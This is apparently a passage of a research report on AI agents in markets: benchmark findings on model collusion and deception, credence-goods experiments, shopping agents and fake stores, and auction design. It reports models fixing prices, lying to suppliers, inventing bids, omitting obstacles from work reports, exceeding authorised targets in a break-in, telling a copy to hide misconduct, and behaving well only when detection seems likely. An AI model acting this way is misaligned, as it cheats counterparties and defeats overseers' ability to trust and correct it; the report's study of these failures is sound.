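Anthropic's models did not improve steadily during 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, formed a price cartel in the Arena that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Futurism reports that it also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied doing so months later in simulated time. Opus 4.7 was similarly deceptive, while Opus 4.8, in May, only fixed prices and did so less often.

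Deceptive negotiation returned in June, when Claude Fable 5 told a supplier about a lower quote from a competitor that did not exist (Andon Labs, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If both models had the same tendency to collude, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent about six times as many messages to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but its rate of collusive messages was also more than double that of Opus 4.8.

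Opus 5 followed in July. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes how it invented supplier bids and ignored complaints, in addition to breaking agreements. By September, Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it still lied to suppliers. OpenAI's models became less honest. GPT-5.5 cited real prices to suppliers, but GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to them.

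Developers' own tests can produce more favourable results. According to TechFeed, Anthropic reported at the launch of Opus 5 that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Andon Labs published its findings five days later. Both results can be correct, because a model may behave well across a broad set of audits and badly in a long business simulation where profit is the only measure.

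OpenAI has reported improvement on a different kind of breach, in which agents go beyond their authorised targets. In July 2026 its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised target when facing a difficult or impossible task. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a developer's claim in a product announcement, and the test did not measure whether a model tells a supplier the truth.

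Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes the system card, the safety document that OpenAI published with its next two models in November. The models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, but they were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Such an omission can lead a principal to pay for unfinished work.

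Lower rates of visible misconduct would not prove that agents cheat less. METR warns that future models that show less misconduct may have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct.

### Does simulated cheating predict real conduct?

Agents in Vending-Bench often recognise that it is a simulation, which is a reason to discount its results. People who bluff at poker do not necessarily lie to their suppliers, and an agent might likewise treat an imaginary business as a game. Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". But its reasoning was inconsistent. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then later in the same run proposed presenting a pricing agreement as "market stabilization".

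Petersson, one of the creators of Vending-Bench, rejects the idea that cheating is harmless if the model knows it is in a simulation. According to TechFeed, he argues that nobody has established that models can separate a benchmark from real operations the way people separate a video game from life. The Hugging Face break-in supports his caution, because agents working on a test harmed a real company. However, it happened in a security exercise, so it provides little evidence of how often a purchasing agent would invent a quote.

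An agent that recognises a safety audit may also behave better than it otherwise would. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, according to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes. Simulated business games could therefore overstate cheating, while safety audits could understate it.

The written reasoning of Opus 4.8 suggests another way real markets might differ from the simulation. Before agreeing to a cartel, the model considered whether anyone would report it and noted that the simulation had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour. It decided that the rules allowed price coordination, accepted the proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. On another occasion it declined to collude because this was "probably against the rules". Andon Labs concludes that when Opus 4.8 behaved well, it seemed to do so for fear of consequences,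 whereas an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had cited ethics.

If that reading is right, such agents would respond to detection and penalties much as offenders do in Becker's model. Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to induce it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoided the acts that are easiest to detect, which would lend the reading a little more support. An agent's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its choice, so an experiment that varied the chance of being caught would provide better evidence.

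The existing results are also hard to reproduce. Language models write the suppliers' replies, so the same agent can get different offers in each run, and most comparisons use only a few runs. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), agents still negotiate, but the suppliers' economics are reproducible. Researchers could use such a simulation to check whether a difference between two models' results comes from the models or from luck with suppliers.

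Real trade would be a more direct test. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven physical vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. AI agents choose the stock, prices and suppliers, and customers make requests over Slack, a workplace messaging service, so a false promise affects a real person. But these customers work in or around the AI industry and may be more alert to an agent's mistakes and lies than ordinary shoppers.

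## Do buyers' agents notice cheating and punish it?

Buyers' agents often miss cheating, and some that suspect it buy anyway. Competition disciplines dishonest sellers only if buyers can recognise the dishonesty and go elsewhere. Dishonesty is hardest to recognise with credence goods, which buyers cannot judge even after paying. In the standard economic model of such markets, a careful buyer can sometimes tell from a price list whether a seller has a reason to cheat.

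### How a price list can reveal an honest seller

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) used this model to test AI agents. A buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be small or big, and only the seller can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the seller $2 and solves only small problems, while a full treatment costs $6 and solves both kinds. The buyer gets $10 in value if the problem is solved and nothing if it isn't, but pays the seller either way. A buyer that stays out of the market gets $1.60. The retailer with the dirty customer file similarly does not know whether the file needs a quick automated pass or a check of every record.

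The seller can cheat in three ways. Under-treatment means giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, which leaves the problem unsolved. Over-treatment means giving the full treatment for a small problem, which wastes $4 of work. Overcharging means giving the cheap treatment and billing for the full one, which only moves money from the buyer to the seller.

Without any rules, a seller earns most by always giving the cheap treatment and charging the higher price. A buyer who expects this pays the higher price for an even chance of a $10 benefit, worth $5 on average. Competition drives that price down to $3, since prices in the model are whole dollars. The seller earns $1 and the buyer $2 on average, but every buyer with a big problem pays for a treatment that doesn't work.

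Now suppose the buyer can verify which treatment it received, perhaps from a log, but still can't tell whether it was the right one. The seller can no longer overcharge. Whether it gives the wrong treatment depends on its markups (price minus cost). If it charges $3 for the cheap treatment and $7 for the full one, it earns $1 either way and gains nothing by choosing the wrong one. If it charges $3 and $8, it earns $1 on the cheap treatment and $2 on the full one, so it gives everyone the full treatment. If it charges $4 and $7, it earns $2 on the cheap treatment and $1 on the full one, so it under-treats.

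A buyer that does this arithmetic will prefer equal markups. At prices of $3 and $7, it pays $5 on average for a problem that is always solved, and keeps $5. At $3 and $8, it pays $8 every time and keeps $2. At $4 and $7, it pays $4 for an even chance of $10 and expects to keep $1, which is less than it would get by staying out. A seller that always over-treats must charge at least $7 to make a profit, which leaves the buyer $3, so it cannot match an honest rival's offer.

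This result depends on two demanding assumptions. Buyers must know the sellers' costs, which are private information in most markets, and a seller who earns the same either way must choose to be honest. Equal markups remove the gain from cheating but don't make honesty more profitable. No price list can do that, because if one treatment has a higher markup, the seller prefers to give it to every buyer, whatever the buyer's problem.

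If the seller is liable for solving the problem, it must give the full treatment for a big problem and has no reason to waste that treatment on a small one. It can still overcharge, so buyers look only at the higher price and no longer need to know anything about markups. Competition drives the higher price down to $5. The seller's average cost is $4, so it again earns $1, and the buyer again keeps $5.

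### GPT-5.1 on both sides of the market

Erlei and Meub put four sellers and four buyers in each market. All were GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025 and has since replaced with the GPT-6 series. The sellers set their prices, learned every buyer's problem and decided how to treat and bill each buyer. The buyers then saw all the prices and chose a seller or stayed out of the market. Because sellers made these decisions before any buyer chose them, the researchers could record planned fraud even when nobody traded.

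The researchers gave some sellers no objective and told others to maximise their own earnings, to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or to maximise the two parties' combined earnings. Combining these four objective settings with three sets of rules made 12 conditions, and the researchers ran 50 one-off markets in each, 600 in all. GPT-5.1 answered all the test questions about the instructions correctly, so misunderstanding the rules is unlikely to explain the results.

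Without rules, most of these markets collapsed. Sellers with no objective asked for $5 and $8 on average, and always planned to give the cheap treatment at the higher price. Buyers could expect to lose $3 on such a deal, and none accepted. But buyers also avoided the sellers with the fairness instruction, who asked for $4 and $8 and mostly planned to be honest. Honest treatment at those prices would have left a buyer with $4 on average. The fair sellers lost business because buyers could not tell them from the others, which is the cost of dishonesty that Akerlof described.

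The markets with verifiable treatment offer a more direct test of whether buyers use markups. Sellers told to maximise their own earnings asked for $5 and $9 on average, a markup of $3 on both treatments, and attracted no buyers. Sellers given no objective asked for $4 and $7, which favours under-treatment, and attracted every buyer. Those buyers accepted a deal worth $1 to them when they could have had $1.60 by staying out. They appear to have looked at the prices and ignored the markups.

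The sellers didn't follow the theory either. Those with equal markups still planned widespread fraud, even though it would have earned them nothing extra at their average prices, so buyers were right to avoid them. A purchasing agent that calculated markups perfectly would have trusted these sellers and ended up worse off.

Under liability, every buyer entered the market, whatever the sellers' instructions. But sellers with no objective, and those maximising their own earnings, charged about $8 for either treatment, which left the buyer $2 instead of the $5 that theory predicts. The simulation also enforced liability automatically by not letting sellers leave a big problem unsolved. A real buyer of a credence good would have to prove that the seller had left the problem unsolved, which Erlei and Meub acknowledge is often impossible.

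### Buyers who keep coming back

Repeated dealings should give buyers more power, because they can drop a seller whose treatment failed. Erlei and Meub ran another 240 markets without liability, each lasting 16 rounds. In half of them, buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, while in the other half the sellers' labels changed at random between rounds.

Prices fell quickly. In the markets without rules where sellers maximised their own earnings, almost every buyer traded from the fourth round on. Those sellers continued to under-treat nearly everyone, and the buyers kept returning once prices were low enough. Erlei and Meub compared the results with those of a 2011 experiment by Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter, in which people played the same game. The table shows how often sellers under-treated buyers who had big problems.

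| Market | People | GPT-5.1, no objective | GPT-5.1, own earnings | GPT-5.1, fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules, anonymous sellers | 73% | 99.8% | 100% | 1.7% |
| No rules, recognisable sellers | 64% | 86.7% | 100% | 4.6% |
| Verifiable treatment, anonymous sellers | 53% | 100% | 97% | 0.2% |
| Verifiable treatment, recognisable sellers | 36% | 99.4% | 100% | 2.3% |

Verification and recognisable sellers together halved under-treatment among people, but barely changed it in any of the three groups of GPT-5.1 sellers in the table. The comparison is not exact, since the human sellers could earn $1.60 by not trading and the simulated sellers could not, but that difference seems too small to explain the gap.

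The AI buyers made sellers compete on price. With no objective or a selfish one, GPT-5.1 sellers received average prices of $2.70 to $4.70, compared with $5.20 to $5.80 in the human markets. Buyers also tended to choose the same seller. A seller that attracted any buyers typically served about three of the four, compared with about 1.5 for a human seller. But a seller can more easily offer a low price if it never pays for the full treatment.

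Erlei and Meub's income figures need more caution than their fraud figures. In the markets without rules where sellers maximised their own earnings, the four buyers together earned $160 over 16 rounds when sellers were anonymous, and only $55 when buyers could recognise them. Erlei and Meub attribute the difference to reputation. But these sellers under-treated every big problem, so only buyers with small problems gained anything. The published averages imply that big problems made up about 31 per cent of trades with anonymous sellers and about 52 per cent of trades with recognisable ones. If half the problems had been big in each case, the buyers would have earned roughly $79 with anonymous sellers and $67 with recognisable ones.

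Recognising sellers therefore probably made little difference to the buyers' income. Both corrected sums are less than the $102 the buyers would have earned by never trading, so the cheated buyers were still wrong to return. A similar imbalance undermines the paper's finding that verification lowered total income among agents with no objective.

One sentence in the seller's instructions had a much larger effect than any of these market rules except liability. Asking sellers to be fair almost eliminated under-treatment, though they over-treated between 25 and 39 per cent of small problems. Asking them to maximise combined earnings also kept under-treatment low, at 3 to 13 per cent. But without verification, these sellers set their prices so low that they lost about $1 a round. A buyer cannot write the instructions for another firm's agent, and that firm has little reason to keep an agent that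 loses money.

### First offers and suspicious bargains

A buyer can switch sellers only if it considers other offers. In Microsoft's simulated Magentic Marketplace, all the models tested strongly favoured the first proposal they received. Answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that offering better quality did. With perfect search, the best models came close to the ideal result for customers, but their performance fell sharply as the market grew. Microsoft also found the models vulnerable to manipulation.

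In a market for skilled work, this bias favours dishonest suppliers. A careful data company needs time to examine the retailer's file before making an offer, while a careless or dishonest rival can send a standard offer at once. If the purchasing agent accepts the first offer, it never compares the two, so the careful supplier gains nothing from its better record. The paper dates from October 2025, so the size of the advantage may be different for current models.

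An informal test of newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, suggests that order still matters. Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* tested nine models on 6,156 imaginary Christmas shopping trips. On about half of the trips, one of the ten listings was an obvious fake, with a perfect rating from tens of thousands of customers and a price between a fifth and a quarter of the others' prices. One fake candle cost $6, while real ones cost $24 to $40.

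The agents bought the fake on 37 per cent of the trips that included it. They chose it 65 per cent of the time when it came first in the list and 34 per cent of the time otherwise. The fake accounted for 19 per cent of purchases when the shopper had no preference and 53 per cent when the shopper asked for the best value. A manager who tells a purchasing agent to find the best value may therefore make the agent easier to cheat.

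Some agents bought fakes even after noticing a problem. Agents wrote 315 times that a deal looked suspicious, and in 137 of those cases they bought the fake. They could ask the shopper a question before buying, but after voicing these suspicions they did so only ten times, always about the size of a pair of slippers. One model, Claude Sonnet, noted that the low price could be a trap, but bought the product after deciding that nothing else in the data confirmed this.

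Results varied widely between models. Claude Opus never bought the fake in 360 attempts, while Gemini 4 Argon bought it in 16 per cent of attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol in 22 per cent. Cheaper models did worse, with Claude Haiku at 60 per cent. One author designed the test and decided what counted as an obvious fake, and the agents could not investigate the shop. Even so, the range shows that a firm's choice of model can matter a great deal, and that one model's failure is weak evidence of how another will do.

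A buyer can most simply punish a bad offer by refusing it, but agents seem to find this difficult even when there is no fraud. The Paypers' *Visa launches benchmark for AI shopping agents* reports that Visa tested 22 models on 15 shopping tasks. The agent had to find out what a customer needed and buy nothing if no product was suitable. The models passed 57.2 per cent of attempts, and 54 per cent of the failures ended in a purchase. In about 23 per cent of all attempts, then, the agent bought something unsuitable or bought before it knew enough to judge.

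### Shopping assistants and fake stores

Fake stores are a cruder fraud than under-treatment. They take the customer's money and deliver a counterfeit or nothing, so the customer usually finds out eventually. But unless someone reports the store, an assistant can recommend it to the next customer.

Shortly before Black Friday 2026, CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* described one such recommendation. When asked where to buy clothes from the streetwear brand Stüssy, the AI search service Perplexity named a fake site as the official one and called it the best place to start for guaranteed authentic items. The example comes from a study by Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeits. Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands in September 2026 and analysed 6,795 answers, according to Infobae's *Los chatbots de IA recomendaron tiendas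 falsas* (2026). A risky site appeared in 15 per cent of Perplexity's answers, 8 per cent of ChatGPT's and 4 per cent of Gemini's.

Those rates average 9 per cent, but CBS News reports that more than 18 per cent of answers "drew on" a fake, infringing or invalid site. The higher figure may include sites that an assistant used as sources but did not show as shops. CBS News does not explain the figure. The 9 per cent figure is easier to check because Podqi analysed the same number of answers from each service.

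Even that figure overstates the number of frauds. According to unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026), Podqi classed 718 of the 4,437 sites it examined as risky, but only 351 were suspected fakes. The other 367 were dead addresses, which are harmless unless someone re-registers them and opens a shop there.

The assistants rarely warned users about risky sites. Of the answers that included one, 57 per cent presented it as a place to shop, 34 per cent listed it without comment and 9 per cent gave a warning. Clubic's *Chatbots IA* adds that ChatGPT gave a warning in 24 per cent of these answers and Perplexity in 2 per cent. A warning did not always help, as when ChatGPT told one user that copies of Birkenstock sandals were common on cut-price marketplaces, then cited a dead site with Birkenstock in its address as a source.

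The type of question also mattered. Questions about a brand's regional websites produced a risky site in 16 per cent of answers, and some of those brands had no regional shops. Questions that simply asked where to buy the brand did so in 6 per cent, but only one of the 82 risky answers carried a warning. Risky sites came up half as often for large brands as for small ones, perhaps because assistants have more reliable pages about large brands to draw on.

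Podqi has a commercial interest in alarming brands, and one of the brands it tested, Madhappy, is its client. It also wrote the questions and included streetwear labels that counterfeiters often copy, so the rates do not apply to everyday shopping. A separate test gives its findings some support. Infobae reports that in July 2026 the company Searchable asked the same three services more than 72,000 questions about British retailers. About one in 15 answers containing web addresses pointed to a dead link, a copy or a different business. Perplexity again had the highest rate, at 10 per cent. In both tests the assistants only recommended shops, so a person could still spot a fake before paying.

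The companies that run the assistants can punish a fake store more effectively than any single buyer can. In June 2026 the scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT's shopping results included copies of two British retailers' sites, Dunelm and Russell & Bromley. Russell & Bromley had gone into administration in January and no longer had an official site. TechSpot's *PSA* quotes a ChatGPT spokesperson saying that the company had removed the fake sites from its search index. Removal cuts a store off from all ChatGPT users at once, whereas one purchasing agent's refusal costs it a single sale.

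But the penalty is small if the fraudster can open another store. CBS News cites Microsoft research that found criminals can now use AI to build a fraudulent shop in minutes, down from days or weeks. By 15 November, the data company Spokeo had identified 65 fake stores imitating 60 brands. Its co-founder, Harrison Tang, told CBS News that platforms try not to send users to such sites but struggle to keep up with the new ones. A fraudster whose store is removed after the first complaints loses little more than a few minutes of work and keeps the money the store has already taken.

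## Which rules make honest bids and cost reports the best strategy?

An agent has no reason to misstate its cost or value if its report affects whether it gets the deal but not the price it pays or receives. An operator can design an auction this way, so that the buyer does not have to detect lies about costs. But this protection works only if bidders act alone, each bidder uses one name, and the operator is honest. Even then, it covers only what bidders say before the deal.

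### Hidden and invented deliveries

The postmen who share out their letters don't bid prices, so when they lie, they lie about which letters they have to deliver. A postman can gain by hiding a letter, as in the earlier example, or by inventing one.

Suppose two postmen each have a letter for a house two miles to the left of the post office and another for a house one mile to the right. Alone, each would walk six miles. If they split the houses, one walks four miles and the other two. Honest postmen toss a coin for the shorter trip, so each expects to walk three miles. Now suppose the first postman claims an extra letter for a house three miles beyond the one on the right. The second postman will refuse the right-hand side, because the eight-mile round trip is longer than the six miles he would walk alone. The liar gets that side, delivers only the real letters and walks two miles.

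The lie fails if the postmen instead draw lots for the whole load, as in the earlier example. The liar has declared a 12-mile round and the other postman a six-mile round, so the liar must take a 3/4 chance of carrying everything to give them equal expected savings. The real letters take six miles, so he now expects to walk 4.5 miles instead of three. There is a 1/4 chance that the other postman must carry everything and asks for a letter that does not exist.

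A fine for missing letters would not stop a lying postman who can produce one on demand, for example by scribbling a note to "Dear Resident". This decoy can benefit him if delivering it adds no distance to his own route but forces a detour on anyone who carries all the letters. He can then claim that taking over the other postman's letters would be too much work, and keep to his own round.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, gave a formal treatment of such tasks. Whether lies can pay depends on how the costs of jobs add up. Let c(X) be the cost of a set of jobs X, and let Y be a larger set that includes X. Tasks are concave if any extra jobs Z add at least as much cost to the smaller load as to the larger one:

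c(X ∪ Z) − c(X) ≥ c(Y ∪ Z) − c(Y).

If tasks are concave and the agents draw lots for the whole load, no agent can gain by hiding jobs, inventing them or creating decoys. Deliveries on streets that branch like a tree are concave, and so are the queries of two agents that share the cost of searching a paid database. Deliveries on streets with loops may not be concave, because a house on the way home from a short round may be a detour from a longer one. On such streets, drawing lots still makes it unprofitable to hide letters, and a large enough fine deters invented letters, but decoys can still be profitable. An operator that does not know what kind of tasks its users will bring cannot count on drawing lots and fines to prevent all three kinds of cheating.

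### Paying the second-lowest bid

A market with prices can use a simpler rule. Rosenschein and Zlotkin imagined a telephone that collects bids from long-distance carriers whenever somebody dials. Suppose three carriers have costs of 18, 20 and 23 cents a minute, including an acceptable profit.

If the lowest bidder wins and is paid what it bid, the 18-cent carrier does best to bid just under 20. It can do this reliably only if it knows its rivals' costs, so carriers will spend money predicting one another's bids when they could have spent it on cutting costs. They will also guess wrong. If the 18-cent carrier expects no rival to go below 22 and bids 21, the 20-cent carrier can win, and the call then costs two cents a minute more to carry than necessary.

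Now suppose the lowest bidder still wins but is paid the second-lowest bid. If all three carriers bid their costs, the 18-cent carrier wins and receives 20 cents. To see why it cannot do better by lying, let m be the lowest bid among its rivals.

Suppose an agent with a cost of 18 bids 21 for the call, and the lowest rival bid is m. If m is above 21, the agent wins and receives m, just as it would with an honest bid. If m is below 18, it loses either way. The lie matters only if m is between 18 and 21, when the agent loses the call and misses the m − 18 it would have earned by bidding honestly.

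Suppose instead it bids 15. If m is above 18, it still wins and receives m, and if m is below 15, it still loses. If m is between 15 and 18, it wins a call that pays less than the 18 it costs, a loss it would have avoided by bidding honestly. The same comparison works for every other false bid, so bidding 18 is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the others do.

The caller pays 20 cents to a carrier that would have accepted 18. But if the carrier were paid what it bid, a well-informed carrier would have bid almost 20, so the rule that encourages honest bids may cost the caller very little extra.

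*Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) breaks the proof into single steps for the Vickrey auction, the version of this rule in which buyers bid for one object. Raising a bid from b to b + 1 matters only if the highest rival bid is exactly b. The bidder then wins an object it values at θ and pays b, so its payoff changes by θ − b. Each step towards the true value therefore helps or makes no difference. Comparing an honest bid directly with a distant one is harder because the bidder has to consider every rival bid between them.

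### Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments

The second-price rule is a special case of Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, which also work for several items or a shared project. Each participant reports what every possible outcome is worth to it, and the operator chooses the outcome with the highest total. Participant i then pays the loss that its presence causes to everyone else:

pᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(x⁻ⁱ) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(x*).

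Here rⱼ is the value that participant j reports, x* is the chosen outcome, and x⁻ⁱ is the outcome the operator would have chosen without participant i. If pᵢ is negative, the participant receives money. The 18-cent carrier receives 20 cents because the call would have cost 20 cents to carry without that carrier.

Varian works through a sale of three identical units to two buyers, here called Ann and Bob. Ann values her first, second and third units at $10, $8 and $5. Bob values his at $9, $7 and $6. Total value is highest when Ann gets two units and Bob gets one. Without Ann, Bob would have had all three units, worth $22 to him, instead of one worth $9, so Ann pays the $13 difference. Without Bob, Ann would have had a third unit worth $5 to her, so Bob pays $5.

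Honesty is the best strategy because the operator calculates the first sum in the formula without using participant i's report, so the report can affect only x*. The participant does best when x* maximises its own true value plus the reported values of the others, and the operator chooses that outcome if the participant reports honestly.

The revelation principle, described earlier, is the reason designers can start by looking for rules like these. In symbols, if Mᵢ(tᵢ) is participant i's best message under some other rules y when its private information is tᵢ, the operator can ask for tᵢ and send that message itself:

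x(t₁, …, tₙ) = y(M₁(t₁), …, Mₙ(tₙ)).

Suppose an operator asks participants for their private information and then sends the messages that are best for each of them. A participant that lies only makes the operator send the wrong message on its behalf. For example, in an auction where the price rises until one bidder remains, a bidder's best plan is to stay until the price reaches the object's value to that bidder. An operator that asks bidders for their values and follows this plan for each of them is running a second-price auction.

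However, honest reports reveal private information, and an agent that carries its owner's limit is a target for anyone who can extract that limit. Varian thought auctions that reward honest reports would ease this problem because they do not use a bidder's limit against the bidder. But he noted that records of past behaviour can help a seller estimate what a buyer is willing to pay. Rasmusson and Janson warned that owners may not want to reveal their valuations to an outside auctioneer.

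If the auctioneer uses today's bids to set tomorrow's minimum price, buyers have a reason to bid low today. *Bring Your Own Objective* (2026), a paper on datacentre networks, proves that honest bidding is the best strategy in repeated second-price auctions, but the proof assumes that a bid does not affect later prices. That assumption may not hold for an agent that buys from the same operator every day.

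### Collusion, false names and dishonest operators

The proof for the telephone auction covers only a carrier acting alone. If the 18-cent and 20-cent carriers have the same owner, the owner can withhold the 20-cent bid. The price then rises to 23 cents, and the owner earns five cents a minute instead of two. If the third carrier also stays out, only a maximum price set in advance protects the caller. Sellers need a minimum price for the same reason. Varian mentions that New Zealand's government forgot to set one when it used second-price auctions for radio spectrum, with unfortunate results.

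The second-price rule can even make a cartel more stable. Suppose the two cheapest carriers have separate owners, who agree that only the 18-cent carrier will bid. The 20-cent carrier cannot gain by breaking the agreement, because it would have to bid below 18 to win and would receive 18, which is less than its cost. If the winner were paid its own bid, the 18-cent carrier would have to bid almost 23 to profit from the agreement, and its partner could win by bidding 22.

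That temptation does not always break up a cartel. *Swimming in Dark Water* (2026) studies a cartel that bid for public contracts in the Swiss canton of Ticino, where winners were paid what they bid. The lowest bid won every tender during the cartel period, so an auditor who checked only whether the cheapest firm had won would have found nothing wrong.

Bidders may also want to hurt each other. Rasmusson and Janson noted that a bidder can gain from a false bid that reduces a competitor's profit. If the 20-cent carrier knows it will lose to a bid of 18 cents, it can bid 18.1 cents and cut the winner's margin from 2 cents to 0.1 cents.

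False names, which can also help a supplier escape bad ratings, let one bidder pose as several and directly change the price in an auction. Suppose an operator uses Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments to sell two blocks of computing time that are useful only together. One bidder values the pair at $100, and a rival values it at $80. If both bid honestly, the first bidder wins and pays $80.

The rival can instead open two accounts and bid $90 for one block from each. Together the bids total $180 and beat the honest bidder's $100. Each account pays $10, because the other bidders' best total would be $100 if that account were absent and is $90 when it takes part. The rival therefore gets a pair it values at $80 for $20. The operator receives $60 less than it would have from honest bids, and the blocks go to the party that values them less.

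Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara showed in 2004 that no auction for bundles can both rule out this false-name bidding and always give the goods to the bidders who value them most. Operators therefore have to verify who is behind each account or accept that the goods will sometimes go to bidders who value them less.

The operator itself may cheat if it profits when the caller pays less. After opening the sealed bids of 18, 20 and 23 cents, it can invent a bid of 18.1 cents and pay the winner that amount instead of 20. Carriers that expect this will bid above their costs, as they do when winners are paid what they bid. The operator could publish signed bids to prove that the second-lowest bid exists, but a signature would not prove that the bid came from an independent carrier.

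Even an honest operator may be unable to afford the payments that make honest reports the best strategy. In the data-cleaning deal from the start of the report, the clean file is worth $1,000 to the retailer and the work costs the supplier $600. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, the retailer pays $600, the cost it imposes on the supplier, and the supplier receives $1,000, the value it creates for the retailer. The operator must cover the $400 difference, which equals the entire gain from the deal.

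Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each have a private limit, and neither can be sure that a deal is worthwhile, no voluntary scheme can secure every worthwhile deal without outside money. An operator could avoid the deficit by fixing a price of $800 in advance and letting each side accept or refuse. Honesty is then the best strategy for both, but a supplier with costs of $850 would turn down a job worth $1,000 to the retailer.

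### How language models bid

Bidders do not always find the strategy that the proofs show is best. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, ran auctions among three copies of the same model, each told to maximise its expected profit. In second-price auctions, GPT-4o's bids differed from its true value by an average of 8.7 per cent of the typical honest bid. The figure was 9.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 55 per cent for the small Llama-3-8B and only 0.2 per cent for GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it bids.

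Shah and colleagues estimate from published statistics that people's bids are off by about 5.7 per cent. People usually bid too much, whereas 81 per cent of GPT-4o's clearly wrong bids were too low.

*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) compared sealed-bid auctions with auctions in which the price rises from zero. In a rising-price auction, the agent decides at each price whether to stay or leave. It doesn't have to work through its rivals' possible bids to see that staying is safe while the price is below its value. The table shows how far the average bid or exit price was from the true value, which ranged from $0 to $49.

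| Model | Sealed second-price auction | Rising-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

These agents played the rising-price auction much better than the other format, although the two are equivalent under the revelation principle. Extra information cannot explain the improvement, because agents in the rising-price auction did not learn when their rivals left.

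Before placing sealed bids, the models most often wrote that they would bid just below their value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense only if the winner pays its own bid. When Zhu and colleagues explained that a bid determines whether the agent wins but not what it pays, the average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95. When the models were asked to predict the other bidders' behaviour, the average error rose from $3.16 to $3.93. So a manager who tells a bidding agent to predict what its rivals will do may make it bid worse.

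Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose bids in sealed auctions differed from their true values by an average of three cents. But when the instructions described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. It often applied the formula for auctions in which winners pay their own bids, where each of three bidders should offer two-thirds of its value. The same wording did not affect the two GPT models. An operator that describes an auction badly can therefore cause agents to bid dishonestly even when the rules make honesty the best strategy, so a firm should test its agent on the exact wording the agent will see.

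These bidders could not message each other. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) studied a market where sellers' agents could. Buyers and sellers posted offers, and each trade was priced at the average of the two matched offers, so a seller's own asking price affected what it received. Regulatory oversight made the sellers less likely to collude, while pressure to make more profit led them to collude sooner and to a greater degree. The agents that formed price cartels in Vending-Bench had also been told to maximise profit. None of these experiments tested whether agents that can talk to each other would form the especially stable cartel that a second-price auction allows.

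### Honest bids for dishonest work

An auction that makes honest bidding the best strategy can still choose a dishonest supplier. Suppose the retailer auctions its data-cleaning job under the second-price rule. Two careful suppliers have costs of $600 and $650, while a third plans to skim the file at a cost of $100 and claim that it checked every record. The third supplier's best bid is its cost, $100. It wins, receives $600 and makes a $500 profit.

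The winning supplier has the lowest cost because it does not intend to do the work. More bidders would make this worse, since each new one might plan to do even less. An auction on price alone favours the supplier that plans to skip the most work, unless somebody checks the finished file before the retailer pays.

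## Who should decide whether a paid-for outcome was delivered?

Someone who gains nothing from a wrong verdict should decide whether the outcome was delivered, but such a judge costs money and still makes mistakes. A contract can leave the decision to the agent that did the work, the payer, an auditor who checks a random sample, an automated grader, or other agents who report on the same work. Any of them can approve an outcome that wasn't delivered, which benefits the agent, or reject one that was, which benefits the payer.

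| Judge | Who gains if bad work passes | Who gains if good work fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that did the work | The supplier, which collects the fee | Nobody |
| Payer | The supplier | The payer, which keeps the money |
| Random auditor | The supplier, and an auditor that skipped the check | The payer, and an auditor paid for each fault it finds |
| Automated grader | The supplier, especially if it runs the grader | The payer, especially if it runs the grader |
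| Other agents | The supplier, and any agents it pays to praise its work | The payer, and any agents that compete with the supplier |

### When the payer decides

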